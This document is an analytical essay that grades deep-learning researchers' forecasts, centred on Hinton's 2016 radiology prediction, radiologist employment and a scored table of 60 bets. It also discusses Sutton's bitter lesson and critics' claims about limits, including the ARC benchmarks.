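Hinton was apparently more tentative about his own field that day. Asked about the next big discoveries, he suggested that researchers might find "new models of neurons" and get better at using huge networks on small datasets. The first idea led him to capsules, which failed. The second came true indirectly, because a huge network can learn from a small dataset if it has already trained on a large one.

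### Can AI read scans better than a radiologist?

AI quickly caught up with radiologists on narrow tests. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* describes CheXNet, a 2017 network that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But radiologists look for anything that might be wrong, while most of the programs on sale look for one condition in one type of image. About 60 per cent of them deal with stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer. A program's accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital, and 38 per cent of the programs that reported their number of test sites in 2024 had used data from only one. When the five-year limit passed in October 2021, AI could beat radiologists at particular questions but not at the whole job of reading a scan.

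Later evidence is much stronger. In 2025, Veronica Hernström, Kristina Lång and colleagues reported a randomised trial of breast screening in Sweden in *The Lancet Digital Health*. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. For half of the roughly 106,000 women in the trial, AI sorted the mammograms by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read only the riskiest. Doctors who worked this way found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 with the usual method, and did 44 per cent fewer readings. The trial did not test AI alone, because a radiologist still read every mammogram.

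The broadest test of AI alone appeared in *Science* on 18 September 2026, about a month before the ten-year limit. Researchers at Alibaba's DAMO Academy and a hospital in Hangzhou built a model that looks for 146 conditions in 18 parts of the abdomen. According to the abstract of *RADAR*, they trained it on more than 400,000 CT examinations and doctors' reports on them, with no extra labelling. The model locates each organ, then learns to match that part of the image to the sentences about it in the report. This is close to what LeCun had hoped for, since the doctors had written the reports for their own purposes and nobody had to outline tumours by hand.

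*首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site The Paper (澎湃新闻), gives the model's results. On nearly 40,000 real examinations, the model had an average AUC of 0.913. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with a condition than to one without it, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the scans of 300 patients, the model did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists, including all 15 juniors and 8 of the 11 seniors. When the radiologists used it as an assistant, they detected about 10 per cent more of the disease and spent 30.7 per cent less time on each scan.

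So the model was better than most radiologists, but not better than the best ones, at reading one type of scan of one part of the body. NIH's *Automated CT scan analysis could fast-track clinical assessments* (March 2026) announced another general model, Merlin, which also reads abdominal CT scans. Checking for many conditions can also produce many false alarms. If a program checks for 146 conditions and wrongly reports each one in 5 per cent of the people who don't have it, a healthy person will get about seven false alarms on average, and a radiologist usually has to sort them out.

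Hinton correctly predicted the direction of progress and that it would come from deep learning. Deep learning did not "do better than radiologists" within five years, but by ten years it did for some scans, if the phrase means doing better than the typical radiologist.

### What happened to the jobs

The advice was clearly wrong. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete*, reported an economist's estimate that the number of active radiologists in the United States had grown by about 10 per cent in ten years. In May 2026 there were 7,469 vacancies, about a fifth of them open for more than 60 days. Radiologists earned an average of $571,000 in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before. Mousa's slightly earlier figure of $520,000 was 48 per cent above the 2015 average, while American consumer prices had risen by roughly a third.

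The Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, reacted to Hinton's warning by investing in AI. *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reported that by 2025 the clinic's radiology department had 40 people working on AI, and its staff of radiologists had grown by 55 per cent since 2016, to more than 400. American hospitals offered 1,478 training places in radiology in 2026, nearly 5 per cent more than in 2025 (RT Medical, 2026).

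The timing of medical training makes the advice look worse. After college, a radiologist spends four years in medical school, a preliminary year in a hospital, four years in radiology and one or two in a subspeciality. A student who entered medical school in autumn 2016 would finish in 2026 or 2027, just as Hinton's longer limit expired, and would find thousands of unfilled jobs. The New Republic's author, a doctor in training, knew at least a few people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

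Hinton has revised the forecast several times. In 2023, according to The New Republic, he gave deep learning another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists. In a 2025 email to Lohr, he wrote that he had spoken too broadly in 2016, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about timing but not direction. He now expected a radiologist and AI to interpret most scans together. Limiting the claim to image analysis fits his prediction but not his advice to stop training radiologists, because a hospital that followed it would also lose the work they do that doesn't involve images.

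In 2026 Hinton gave Big Technology a franker account. He had based his idea of a radiologist on a former student, a doctor who had written a physics thesis with him on Boltzmann machines, did not much like people, and took a job that involved only interpreting scans. Hinton said he had been "way early" but still expected AI to read nearly all scans eventually. He also restated his original prediction, saying it was that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years. That is a claim about adoption, and it is stronger than his recorded prediction, which was about whether AI or radiologists would do better.

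### Why automating the task did not remove the job

Hinton's former student was not typical. A 2012 study of three hospitals, which Mousa cites, found that staff radiologists spent only 36 per cent of their time interpreting images and the rest supervising examinations, advising other doctors, teaching and checking orders for scans. If AI cuts reading time by 30.7 per cent, as in the DAMO test, such a radiologist saves about 11 per cent of the working day. One of Mousa's readers objected that many radiologists now work from home and do little except read scans. Those radiologists would save close to 30.7 per cent.

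Even that need not eliminate any jobs if doctors order more scans. Reading time per scan would fall to 69.3 per cent of its old level, so total reading time would stay the same if the number of scans rose by 44 per cent. Imaging has grown that much before. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, a hospital in Vancouver found that its radiologists became 27 per cent more productive on ordinary X-rays and 98 per cent more productive on CT scans. Between 2000 and 2008 imaging per insured American rose by 60 per cent, and no radiologists lost their jobs because of the switch to digital. Economists call this elastic demand, and Hinton now names it as the first thing he got wrong.

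Rules about payment and liability also protect radiologists' jobs. Medicare and Medicaid, the American public insurance programmes, pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Diagnostic errors account for about a third of American malpractice payouts, and insurers fear that one faulty program could harm many patients at once. Some policies therefore exclude any diagnosis that software makes alone. IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes, is one of the few programs allowed to work without a doctor. It may do so only for adults with no earlier diagnosis of such damage and only with good photographs, and its maker covers clinics for its mistakes.

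Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, has said that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion piece, quotes Katz but argues that the technology is not ready to replace radiologists on any meaningful scale. If Katz is right, a change in the rules could quickly reduce the number of jobs, whereas the jobs would survive the change if rising demand is the main reason they have lasted. The record so far cannot show which explanation is the main one, because the rules have stayed in place throughout.

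Gans argues that radiologists' survival should reassure other workers, because radiology looked easier to automate than most jobs. But most workers don't have a law that reserves the final step for them, or customers who want more of the service whenever it gets cheaper. Hinton makes this distinction too, and he expects AI to replace call-centre staff because people won't make many more calls if calls become cheap.

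Gans and two fellow economists also did better than Hinton in their 2018 book, *Prediction Machines*. They knew less than he did about neural networks, but they listed what radiologists do besides finding abnormalities, such as choosing which image to take and overruling the machine when they have information it lacks. They concluded that people would still be needed in the short and medium term.

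### The RE•WORK predictions, five years on and now

The forecasts that RE•WORK collected from its speakers came due at the end of 2020. RE•WORK reprinted Sutskever's answer, apparently in late 2019, when he was about to return to its conference to discuss whether his predictions had come true. The reprint kept the words "in the next 5 years", so a reader who saw only that version would think his predictions came due in 2024. The table uses the original date.

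| Prediction | End of 2020 | December 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much deeper models (Sutskever) | Language models went from 4 layers to GPT-3's 96, but image networks mostly stopped at around 150 | Still about 100 layers in the largest open models | Held in part |
| Learning from many fewer training cases (Sutskever) | Right for each new task, wrong for training as a whole | The same, with far more pre-training data | Held in part |
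| More accurate speech and image recognition (Sutskever) | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Networks that summarise a video clip (Goodfellow) | Short captions for short clips | Detailed accounts of long videos | Held in part |
| Networks that generate short videos (Goodfellow) | Clips of about two seconds | Routine | Held |
| Networks as the standard solution in language and robotics (Goodfellow) | Language yes, robotics no | Language yes, robotics increasingly | Held in part |
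| Networks as an important tool in other sciences, such as for proteins and drugs (Goodfellow) | Protein structure, and a new antibiotic | An AI-designed drug in trials with patients | Held |
| Networks efficient enough for cheap phones (Szegedy) | Yes for images | Yes for small models, no for the largest | Held |
| More unsupervised, reinforcement and multimodal learning (Kavukcuoglu and Graves) | Yes, though reinforcement learning mostly meant games | All three are central | Held |
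| Deep learning beats older language methods and advances in reinforcement learning (Abbeel) | Yes | Yes | Held |
| Bigger, more complex systems built from swappable parts (Karpathy) | Bigger, but simpler | One repeated block, with some added modules | Held in part |
| Hybrids in which networks perceive and other programs reason (Duffy) | Yes, as in AlphaGo | Networks do much of the reasoning | Held |

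Goodfellow's answer was the boldest, and some of it came true only just in time. In 2019 a team at DeepMind generated videos of up to 48 frames with a GAN, Goodfellow's own invention. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won an international test of protein structure prediction with a median score of 92.4 out of 100. The results came out on 30 November 2020, a month before the deadline. Earlier that year James Stokes and colleagues at MIT had used a neural network to find an antibiotic, halicin, among known compounds, though this fell some way short of designing a medicine. Insilico Medicine reported trial results in patients for an AI-designed lung drug in 2025. Goodfellow had also predicted that networks would summarise video clips, but programs could already write one-sentence captions for short clips in 2015, so he presumably meant more.

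Christian Szegedy, who designed image networks at Google, had good evidence for his forecast. He pointed out that the networks of 2015 already performed better than rivals from a year earlier with one-fifteenth as many parameters. Google's MobileNet reduced the number further in 2017. It scored 70.6 per cent on ImageNet with 4.2 million parameters, while VGG-16, a leading network of 2014, scored 71.5 per cent with 138 million.

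Sutskever's forecast that models would learn from fewer cases came true for labelled examples. In 2020 Ting Chen, Hinton and colleagues at Google trained a standard network without labels and then gave it the labels for only a tenth of ImageNet. It scored higher than the same design trained with all the labels. GPT-3 could pick up a task from a handful of examples in its prompt, but only after pre-training on a huge amount of text.

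Karpathy expected networks to become more complicated, with each new design using earlier ones as components. He was right that teams would pre-train parts and fine-tune them together. But almost every branch of the field adopted the Transformer, which repeats one simple block many times. In December 2021, Karpathy called this consolidation "incredible".

Nigel Duffy of Sentient Technologies correctly predicted that neural networks would be combined with other methods in 2020. That year, the best systems for board games combined networks with a separate search program, and driverless cars combined them with conventional planning software. The prediction has since become less accurate, because reasoning models now do much of the work that Duffy expected other methods to do.

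No answer in the table was scored "failed", mainly because the speakers predicted more of what was already happening. The scores don't count omissions, however. None of the thirteen people predicted the most important development of the five years, which was that one network trained to continue text would translate, write programs and answer questions. Sutskever came closest when he said, in another answer in the profile that RE•WORK reprinted, that he had "no doubt" that the recently introduced attention models were "here to stay".

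### A video, a monkey and one second of thought

In a Reddit session in November 2014, Hinton said he would be disappointed if, within five years, no program could "watch a YouTube video and tell a story about what happened", though he added that he had had a lot of disappointments. When the five years ended in November 2019, the best programs wrote only a sentence or two about short clips. Hinton's hope came true in February 2024, a little over four years late, when Google showed that its Gemini 1.5 Pro model could pick out plot points and small details in a 44-minute silent film by Buster Keaton.

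Schmidhuber set a longer deadline at the ICML panel in July 2015. According to the *Brief Summary of the Panel Discussion at DL Workshop @ICML 2015*, he believed that machines would have animal-level intelligence in ten years. His example was a capuchin monkey that wants a fruit at the top of a tree. Without apparent effort, it plans a series of smaller goals, walking to the tree, climbing it and grabbing the fruit. By July 2025 language models could make much longer plans in text and computer code, which is the best argument in Schmidhuber's favour. But the forecast failed, because the example included carrying out the plan, and robots still struggled with much simpler tasks. V-JEPA 2, published the month before, often failed to pick up and place an unfamiliar object.

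Andrew Ng's forecast had a vaguer date. In *Harvard Business Review* in November 2016, he told managers that, as a rule of thumb, AI can probably automate a mental task "either now or in the near future" if a typical person can do it with less than one second of thought. This resembles Sutskever's argument about 0.1 seconds, but Ng allowed ten times as long and added "probably".

Working out what a pronoun refers to was a good test of the rule. In the sentence "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", a person knows at once that "it" means the trophy. The best program in a 2016 contest on such sentences got 58 per cent right. By 2019 the best language models got about 90 per cent, so in this case "the near future" meant about three years. The rule still has exceptions, such as photographs altered to fool a network.

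The rule was less useful as a guide to what AI could not do. Ng had not said that longer tasks were safe from automation, but a manager could easily have read the rule that way, and reasoning models now spend minutes or hours on a problem. Ng was right about one-second tasks, but the rule became obsolete because machines can now do much more than it covered.

### Were the errors early or late?

Nearly all the dated forecasts of capability that missed were too optimistic. Efros allowed one year for label-free training to catch up in object detection, and it took about five. Hinton allowed five years for a program that could tell the story of a video, and it took a little over nine. He also allowed five years for reading scans, and after ten a general model beat most radiologists at one kind of scan. Both of Hinton's forecasts took roughly twice as long as he predicted. Three cases are too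 few to establish a rule, and most of Goodfellow's forecasts came true on time.

Most underestimates of AI were claims about what it would not do, such as LeCun's 2022 claim about objects on tables, which held up for about a year. By their own later accounts, the founders also set too distant a date for machines surpassing people.

Adoption is much harder to predict from the state of the technology, and a tool can even become common before it works well. American regulators approved an early kind of computer-aided diagnosis for mammograms in 1998. From 2001 Medicare paid radiologists about $7 extra per mammogram for using it. These payments made the software common, and by 2010 radiologists used it on roughly 74 per cent of mammograms. But a study of 430,000 mammograms found that clinics with the software did 20 per cent more biopsies and detected no more cancers. In a 2004 experiment, specialists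 who used the software's prompts caught barely half of the cancers, while those without them caught 68 per cent, partly because doctors took the absence of a prompt as a sign that the image was clear. Medicare ended the extra payment in 2018. Today, payment rules keep much better software in the role of assistant.

The ICML panel's two main expectations, medicine and dialogue, show the same difference. LeCun, Hassabis, Lawrence and Murphy named medicine as a next big thing, with LeCun interested in medical images and Hassabis in drug discovery. LeCun and Hassabis also named dialogue. These were all good choices on capability. DeepMind's work on proteins won Hassabis a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and the US Food and Drug Administration has approved more than 1,000 medical AI applications, about three-quarters of them in radiology.

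But dialogue systems spread far faster. Anyone could use ChatGPT without a licence, an insurer's consent or a doctor's signature, and the bank UBS estimated that it reached 100 million users within about two months of its release. A decade after the panel, only about half of American radiologists used any AI at work, and in a 2025 survey only 19 per cent of those who had tried it in radiology reported a high degree of success.

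Hinton's mistake about jobs is therefore better evidence of how hospitals work than of how well networks learn, although critics now cite it against his warnings about AI safety.

| Bet | Direction | Method | Timing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning will do better than radiologists (Hinton, 2016) | Right for reading some scans | Right | Wrong at five years, partly right at ten | Held in part |
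| People should stop training radiologists (Hinton, 2016) | Wrong | Not applicable | Wrong at five years and at ten | Failed |
| Deep learning will match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years (Hinton, 2023) | Likely for reading scans | None given | 2033 to 2038 | Open |
| A program will tell the story of a YouTube video (Hinton, 2014) | Right | None given | A little over four years late | Held in part |
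| Machines will have animal-level intelligence (Schmidhuber, 2015) | Right about planning, wrong about acting | None given | Missed July 2025 | Failed |
| AI can probably automate mental tasks of under a second (Ng, 2016) | Right, with some exceptions | None given | "Now or in the near future" | Held |
| Attention models are here to stay (Sutskever, about 2015) | Right | Right | None given | Held |
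| Medicine is a next big thing (LeCun, Hassabis, Lawrence and Murphy, 2015) | Right about capability, slower in adoption | None given | None given | Held in part |

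## What separated the bets that held from those that failed?

Hinton's forecast about radiologists was partly right about what networks could do but wrong about what hospitals would do. One bet cannot show whether that split is typical, so the table below lists 60 bets from 2012 to 2025. It omits the 1995 wager between Jackel and Vapnik, which predates the revival.

In the columns for direction (D), method (M) and timing (T), ✓ means right, ½ means partly right, ✗ means wrong, and – means the person made no claim of that kind. Open bets have no marks yet.

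| Who | Year | Claim | D | M | T | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krizhevsky, Sutskever, Hinton | 2012 | Faster chips and bigger datasets will improve results | ✓ | ✓ | – | Held |
| Sutskever | 2014 | Good next-token prediction captures whole texts | ✓ | ✓ | – | Held |
| Bahdanau, Cho, Bengio | 2014 | A fixed-length vector is a bottleneck that attention removes | ✓ | ✓ | – | Held |
| Sutskever | 2015 | Unsupervised learning will bring an explosion of uses | ✓ | – | – | Held |
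| LeCun, Bengio, Hinton | 2015 | Unsupervised learning will matter far more | ✓ | – | – | Held |
| LeCun, Hassabis | 2015 | Question answering and dialogue come next | ✓ | – | – | Held |
| Hinton, Vinyals, Dean | 2015 | Small networks can learn from large ones | ✓ | ✓ | – | Held |
| Sutskever | 2015 | Attention models are here to stay | ✓ | ✓ | – | Held |
| Sutskever | 2015 | Better speech and image recognition | ✓ | – | ✓ | Held |
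| Goodfellow | 2015 | Networks will generate short videos | ✓ | – | ✓ | Held |
| Goodfellow | 2015 | Networks will become a tool for other sciences | ✓ | – | ✓ | Held |
| Szegedy | 2015 | Networks will run on cheap phones | ✓ | – | ✓ | Held |
| Kavukcuoglu, Graves | 2015 | More unsupervised, reinforcement and multimodal learning | ✓ | – | ✓ | Held |
| Abbeel | 2015 | Deep learning will beat older language methods | ✓ | – | ✓ | Held |
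| Duffy | 2015 | Networks will work alongside other programs | ✓ | – | ✓ | Held |
| Ng | 2016 | AI can automate one-second mental tasks | ✓ | – | ✓ | Held |
| Shazeer, Hinton, Dean | 2017 | Routing to experts allows far larger networks | ✓ | ✓ | – | Held |
| Dean | 2012 | Asynchronous training works on thousands of machines | ✓ | ½ | – | In part |
| Sutskever | 2014 | A very big network with enough data will succeed | ✓ | ½ | – | In part |
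| Sutskever | 2014 | Ten layers can match 0.1 seconds of human thought | ½ | ✗ | – | In part |
| Sutskever | 2014 | Put each layer on its own GPU | ✓ | ½ | – | In part |
| Krizhevsky | 2014 | Split different kinds of layer in different ways | ✓ | ½ | – | In part |
| Hinton | 2014 | Pooling is a big mistake | ✓ | ✗ | – | In part |
| Hinton | 2014 | A program will tell the story of a video | ✓ | – | ✗ | In part |
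| Efros | 2014 | Label-free training will match R-CNN | ✓ | – | ✗ | In part |
| Schmidhuber | 2015 | No new AI winter | ✓ | ½ | – | In part |
| Schmidhuber | 2015 | Recurrent networks will matter even more | ½ | ✗ | – | In part |
| Schmidhuber | 2015 | Code for true AI will be short | ½ | – | – | In part |
| LeCun, Bengio, Hinton | 2015 | Recurrent networks with attention will read documents | ✓ | ½ | ✓ | In part |
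| Sutskever | 2015 | The Neural Turing Machine is a very important step | ✓ | ✗ | – | In part |
| Sutskever | 2015 | Little reason not to use dropout | ½ | – | – | In part |
| Sutskever | 2015 | Very large minibatches work less well | ½ | – | – | In part |
| Sutskever | 2015 | Much deeper models | ½ | – | ✓ | In part |
| Sutskever | 2015 | Learning from many fewer cases | ½ | – | ✓ | In part |
| Goodfellow | 2015 | Networks will summarise video clips | ✓ | – | ½ | In part |
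| Goodfellow | 2015 | Networks will be standard in language and robotics | ½ | – | ½ | In part |
| Karpathy | 2015 | Bigger, more complex systems with swappable parts | ½ | – | ✓ | In part |
| LeCun, Hassabis, Lawrence, Murphy | 2015 | Medicine is a next big thing | ½ | – | – | In part |
| LeCun | 2016 | Machines will learn from raw images, video and text | ✓ | ✗ | ½ | In part |
| LeCun | 2016 | Reinforcement learning is only the cherry | ½ | – | – | In part |
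| LeCun | 2016 | GANs are the most interesting idea in ten years | ✓ | ✗ | – | In part |
| Hinton | 2016 | Deep learning will do better than radiologists | ½ | ✓ | ½ | In part |
| Sutskever | 2024 | Useful inspiration from biology amounted to neurons | ½ | – | – | In part |
| Sutskever | 2025 | Research takes over from scaling | ✓ | ½ | ✓ | In part |
| Sutskever | 2014 | The LSTM is the way to build language models | – | ✗ | – | Failed |
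| Sutskever | 2015 | Training needs enough data to specify every connection | ✗ | ✗ | – | Failed |
| Sutskever | 2015 | Learning is impossible without many labels | ✗ | ✗ | – | Failed |
| LeCun | 2015 | Universities will close the computing gap | ✗ | – | – | Failed |
| Schmidhuber | 2015 | Animal-level intelligence in ten years | ½ | – | ✗ | Failed |
| Hinton | 2016 | Stop training radiologists | ✗ | – | ✗ | Failed |
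| Sabour, Frosst, Hinton | 2017 | Capsules will overtake convolutional networks | ✗ | ✗ | – | Failed |
| Hinton | 2017 | Progress needs a replacement for backpropagation | ✗ | – | – | Failed |
| LeCun | 2018 | Nobody should use minibatches above 32 | ✗ | – | – | Failed |
| LeCun | 2022 | No language model will learn that objects move with tables | ✗ | ✗ | – | Failed |
| Sutskever | 2024 | Pipelining is not wise | ✗ | – | – | Failed |
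| Frankle | 2022 | A Transformer-like model will still lead in 2027 | | | | Open |
| Hinton | 2023 | Backpropagation may learn better than the brain | | | | Open |
| Hinton | 2023 | AI will match radiologists in 10 or 15 years | | | | Open |
| Sutskever | 2024 | Pre-training as we know it will end | | | | Open |
| LeCun | 2025 | Text prediction is a dead end | | | | Open |

### The count

Of the 60 bets, 17 held, 27 held in part, 11 failed and five are still open. Excluding the open bets, 31 per cent held outright and 80 per cent held at least in part.

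The Wilson interval gives the range of underlying success rates that fit such a count. For a hit rate p over n bets, with z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

This gives 20 to 44 per cent on the strict reading and 68 to 88 per cent on the lenient one, so the answer depends mainly on how much credit a half-right claim deserves.

The formula also assumes that the bets are independent, and they are not. Six of them rest on the idea that networks improve as they grow: the 2012 claim about chips and data, and Sutskever's claims about next-token prediction, very big networks, ten layers, deeper models, and speech and images. Counting those six as one bet that held in part barely changes the results, lowering the strict rate to 28 per cent and the lenient rate to 78. But the founders also trained together and read the same papers. If their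 55 verdicts count as only about 25 independent ones, the lenient interval widens to between 61 and 91 per cent.

### Direction, method and timing

The forecasters predicted the direction of progress much more accurately than the method. Of the 54 settled bets that gave a direction, 31 were right and 9 were wrong. Of the 25 that named a method, 7 were right and 11 were wrong. Among the 24 bets graded on both, the prediction of direction scored higher than the prediction of method in 13, the same in 10, and lower only in Hinton's forecast about scans.

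Part of this gap comes from the marking, because a direction is vaguer than a method and can be marked more generously. The Neural Turing Machine has a tick for direction because networks now use external tools, but Sutskever was praising a particular design. Without the direction ticks for the Neural Turing Machine, pooling and GANs, direction would still be ahead by 10 bets to 1.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) offers a reason by distinguishing progress by grind, which needs a lot of work and money, from progress by insight, which needs a new idea. People predict grind fairly well, as Moore's law shows, but nobody knows when a new idea will arrive. The paper's example of an insight nobody could date was proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers that Levent Alpöge has since proved with Anthropic's Claude. Scaling was mostly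 grind, while the Transformer and diffusion models were insights.

Of the 21 dated bets, 13 came true on time, but ten of those came from the RE•WORK survey, whose speakers mostly predicted more of what was already happening. Only three of the nine bets from elsewhere were on time, and all three had loose dates such as "the next few years".

### The bitter lesson

A well-known explanation of why some methods win comes from the reinforcement learning pioneer Rich Sutton. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that general methods that can use more computation win in the long run because computation keeps getting cheaper. In his account, building researchers' own knowledge of a problem into a program is satisfying and helps at first, but progress then stalls, and a method based on search or learning eventually overtakes the program.

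The program that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand chess. The same thing happened in Go 20 years later. In a 1970s speech recognition contest, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract.

Several bets in the table fit this account. Capsules failed, and they relied on simple built-in ideas about space and objects, which Sutton specifically warned against. Sutskever's claim that learning needs human labels also failed. The bets on next-token prediction, attention and mixtures of experts held. All three methods assume little about the world and can make use of enormous amounts of computation.

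The LSTM is harder to explain. It contained no built-in knowledge of language, yet it lost to the Transformer because it could not use many chips at once on a single text. Convolution is also hard to explain, because it builds in the assumption that an object looks the same wherever it appears, yet it dominated computer vision for years. Sutton's essay allows for it as an exception. He also wrote after AlexNet and the Transformer, so he already knew about most of the successes in the table. Language models were a later test, and in September 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Richard Sutton*, that their skill with language had surprised him, though he was pleased that general-purpose methods had "totally won".

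In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton calls language models both a positive and a negative example of his lesson, because they use vast computation but get their knowledge from human writing, which is finite. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. Patel objected that a language model could be the starting point for such learning. Sutton replied that starting from human knowledge is harmless in principle but has always turned out badly in practice, because researchers become attached to it.

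AlphaZero supports him, since it beat its predecessor AlphaGo at Go without studying human games. DeepSeek's R1-Zero supports Patel, because it began as a model trained on human text and then improved greatly through trial and reward. Rogers (2026), in *The human knowledge loophole in the 'bitter lesson' for LLMs*, adds that the comparison with games fails for language, because a program can generate endless games of Go but cannot make up the facts that belong in a summary.

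Sutton's proposed alternative, OaK, sets its own sub-problems and keeps learning while in use. At MIT in May 2026 he admitted he could not show large-scale examples, because networks still cannot reliably learn new things without forgetting old ones, according to The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026). He also told Patel that the bitter lesson describes 70 years of history and need not hold for the next 70.

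### Four smaller explanations

Claims that were easy to test were corrected sooner. Researchers showed within weeks that networks could do without pooling, and within about a year that a language model could track an object on a moving table. This fits the research on expertise that Armstrong and Sotala summarise, in which experts do well on repeated tasks with quick feedback. Someone who trains networks gets such feedback every day, while someone who forecasts hospital staffing gets almost none. But ease of testing does not stop people from making mistakes. LeCun's rule about minibatches was easy to test, and colleagues in his own laboratory had published evidence against it ten months before he stated it. Capsules were easy to test on small images, but it still took six years for a broad study to find that they did not build the hierarchies Hinton wanted.

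These bets give little support to the idea that people overrate their own inventions. Of the ten settled bets on a design the forecaster had helped create, four held, five held in part, and only the one on capsules failed. The five partial successes do show some overconfidence, since later designs replaced or limited all of them. But the group still has a better record than the table as a whole, perhaps because researchers know their own designs best, or because people become famous for inventions that worked.

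Arguments from biology were more reliable for choosing a general direction than for designing a specific method. Sutskever reasoned from the brain that a large network could succeed, and LeCun, Bengio and Hinton reasoned from the way animals learn that unlabelled data would matter. They were right about both. When forecasters took a specific design or number from the brain, as with ten layers, capsules and brain-like hardware, none of their methods was marked fully right in the table. Convolution is the main exception, but it predates the predictions in the table by decades.

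Claims about technology also did better than claims about institutions and jobs, though the difference could easily be luck. Five settled bets depended largely on how organisations would behave: AI winters, university computing, the effect of short code on monopolies, radiology training and the spread of AI in medicine. None held outright, and two failed. If the verdicts had fallen at random, all five would have missed outright success about one time in seven.

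### Claims about limits

Bets about what would not work failed more often than the rest. Eleven settled bets were that a technique would not work well, or that nothing else would. Six of them failed, four held in part and one held. Only five of the other 44 settled bets failed. The six failures were about labels, data for every connection, backpropagation, minibatches, pipelining and objects on tables. The bet that held was that a fixed-length vector is a bottleneck, and Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio had already built something that removed it.

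A pattern found by searching a table needs testing on other cases. The claims of deep learning's critics provide a test, because most of those claims were about limits.

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, listed ten problems in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* in January 2018. He was right that people often could not fully trust a network's answers, and that is still true. He also argued that deep learning would need other techniques to reach general intelligence, which is still unsettled. In March 2022 he published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in *Nautilus*. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and GPT-4 in March 2023.

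In May 2022 Marcus made a better bet. He offered Elon Musk $100,000 that AI would not manage three of five tasks by 2029: following a film, answering questions about a novel, cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and turning published proofs into a form that a computer can check. Musk did not accept. Models can already follow long films and novels and formalise many proofs, so Marcus may well lose, though the words "reliably" and "arbitrary" in his terms leave room for dispute.

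François Chollet, then at Google, made an even clearer mistake in his July 2017 blog post *The limitations of deep learning*. He wrote that nobody could train a network to read a product description and write the program, even with millions of descriptions paired with their source code, but coding models now do this routinely.

Chollet's most useful claim came with a test. In 2019 he published ARC, a set of puzzles made of coloured grids. The solver sees a few pairs of grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. People find this easy, and two testers scored 97 and 98 per cent, according to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). Chollet argued that language models would not solve the puzzles just by getting larger. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o about 5 per cent in 2024, so he was right about scaling up pre-training. But in a 2017 post he had also claimed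 that deep learning could not reason, however much data it had, and in December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent.

The tests have since become harder, and models have caught up each time. ARC Prize, which runs the tests, reported that the best commercial model scored 37.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 in late 2025. Its *Results* lists a score of 95.8 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 by November 2026. In that year's contest, where entries had to run offline, the winning score rose from 24.03 to 91.25 per cent.

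*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the launch paper for the benchmark's third version, introduced small games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and the goal themselves. Humans can solve all of them. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with software that preserves its hidden reasoning between moves. On the standard setup, where a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, it scored 70.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2, as Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026*. The organisers plan a fourth version for early 2027, about inventing new ideas.

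The organisers were also wrong to expect that AI would need many more moves than people even when it solved a game. In September GPT-6 Astra used fewer moves than the median successful player on 96 per cent of levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It did so partly by inventing an algebraic shorthand for the state of each game, and in another setup it wrote its own maze solver. Marcus and Chollet had both argued that AI needs symbols and programs. These did help, but the network learned to produce them without engineers building them in.

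| Bet | Direction | Method | Timing | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People cannot fully trust a network's answers (Marcus, 2018) | Right | Not applicable | None given | Held |
| Deep learning is hitting a wall (Marcus, 2022) | Wrong | Not applicable | Wrong within a year | Failed |
| AI will not manage three of five tasks (Marcus, 2022) | Leaning against him | Not applicable | 2029 | Open |
| No network will write a program from a product description (Chollet, 2017) | Wrong | Wrong | None given | Failed |
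| Size alone will not solve ARC (Chollet, 2019 onwards) | Right about pre-training | Wrong to put reasoning out of reach | None given | Held in part |
| AI will need more moves than people (ARC Prize, 2026) | Wrong | Not applicable | Wrong within six months | Failed |

The critics' claims about limits did about as badly as the founders' own. That supports the pattern, but the pattern may be specific to the period, since almost any claim that something cannot work is likely to fail in a decade of rapid progress. A 1965 report by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, which attacked the AI methods of the day, fared better. Muehlhauser read it closely and judged its criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons.

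### How much is selection?

People call these four researchers founders because their central bet succeeded. Suppose 1,000 researchers each spend a career on an idea with a 1 per cent chance of success. About ten will succeed and become famous, even if all 1,000 have equally good judgment.

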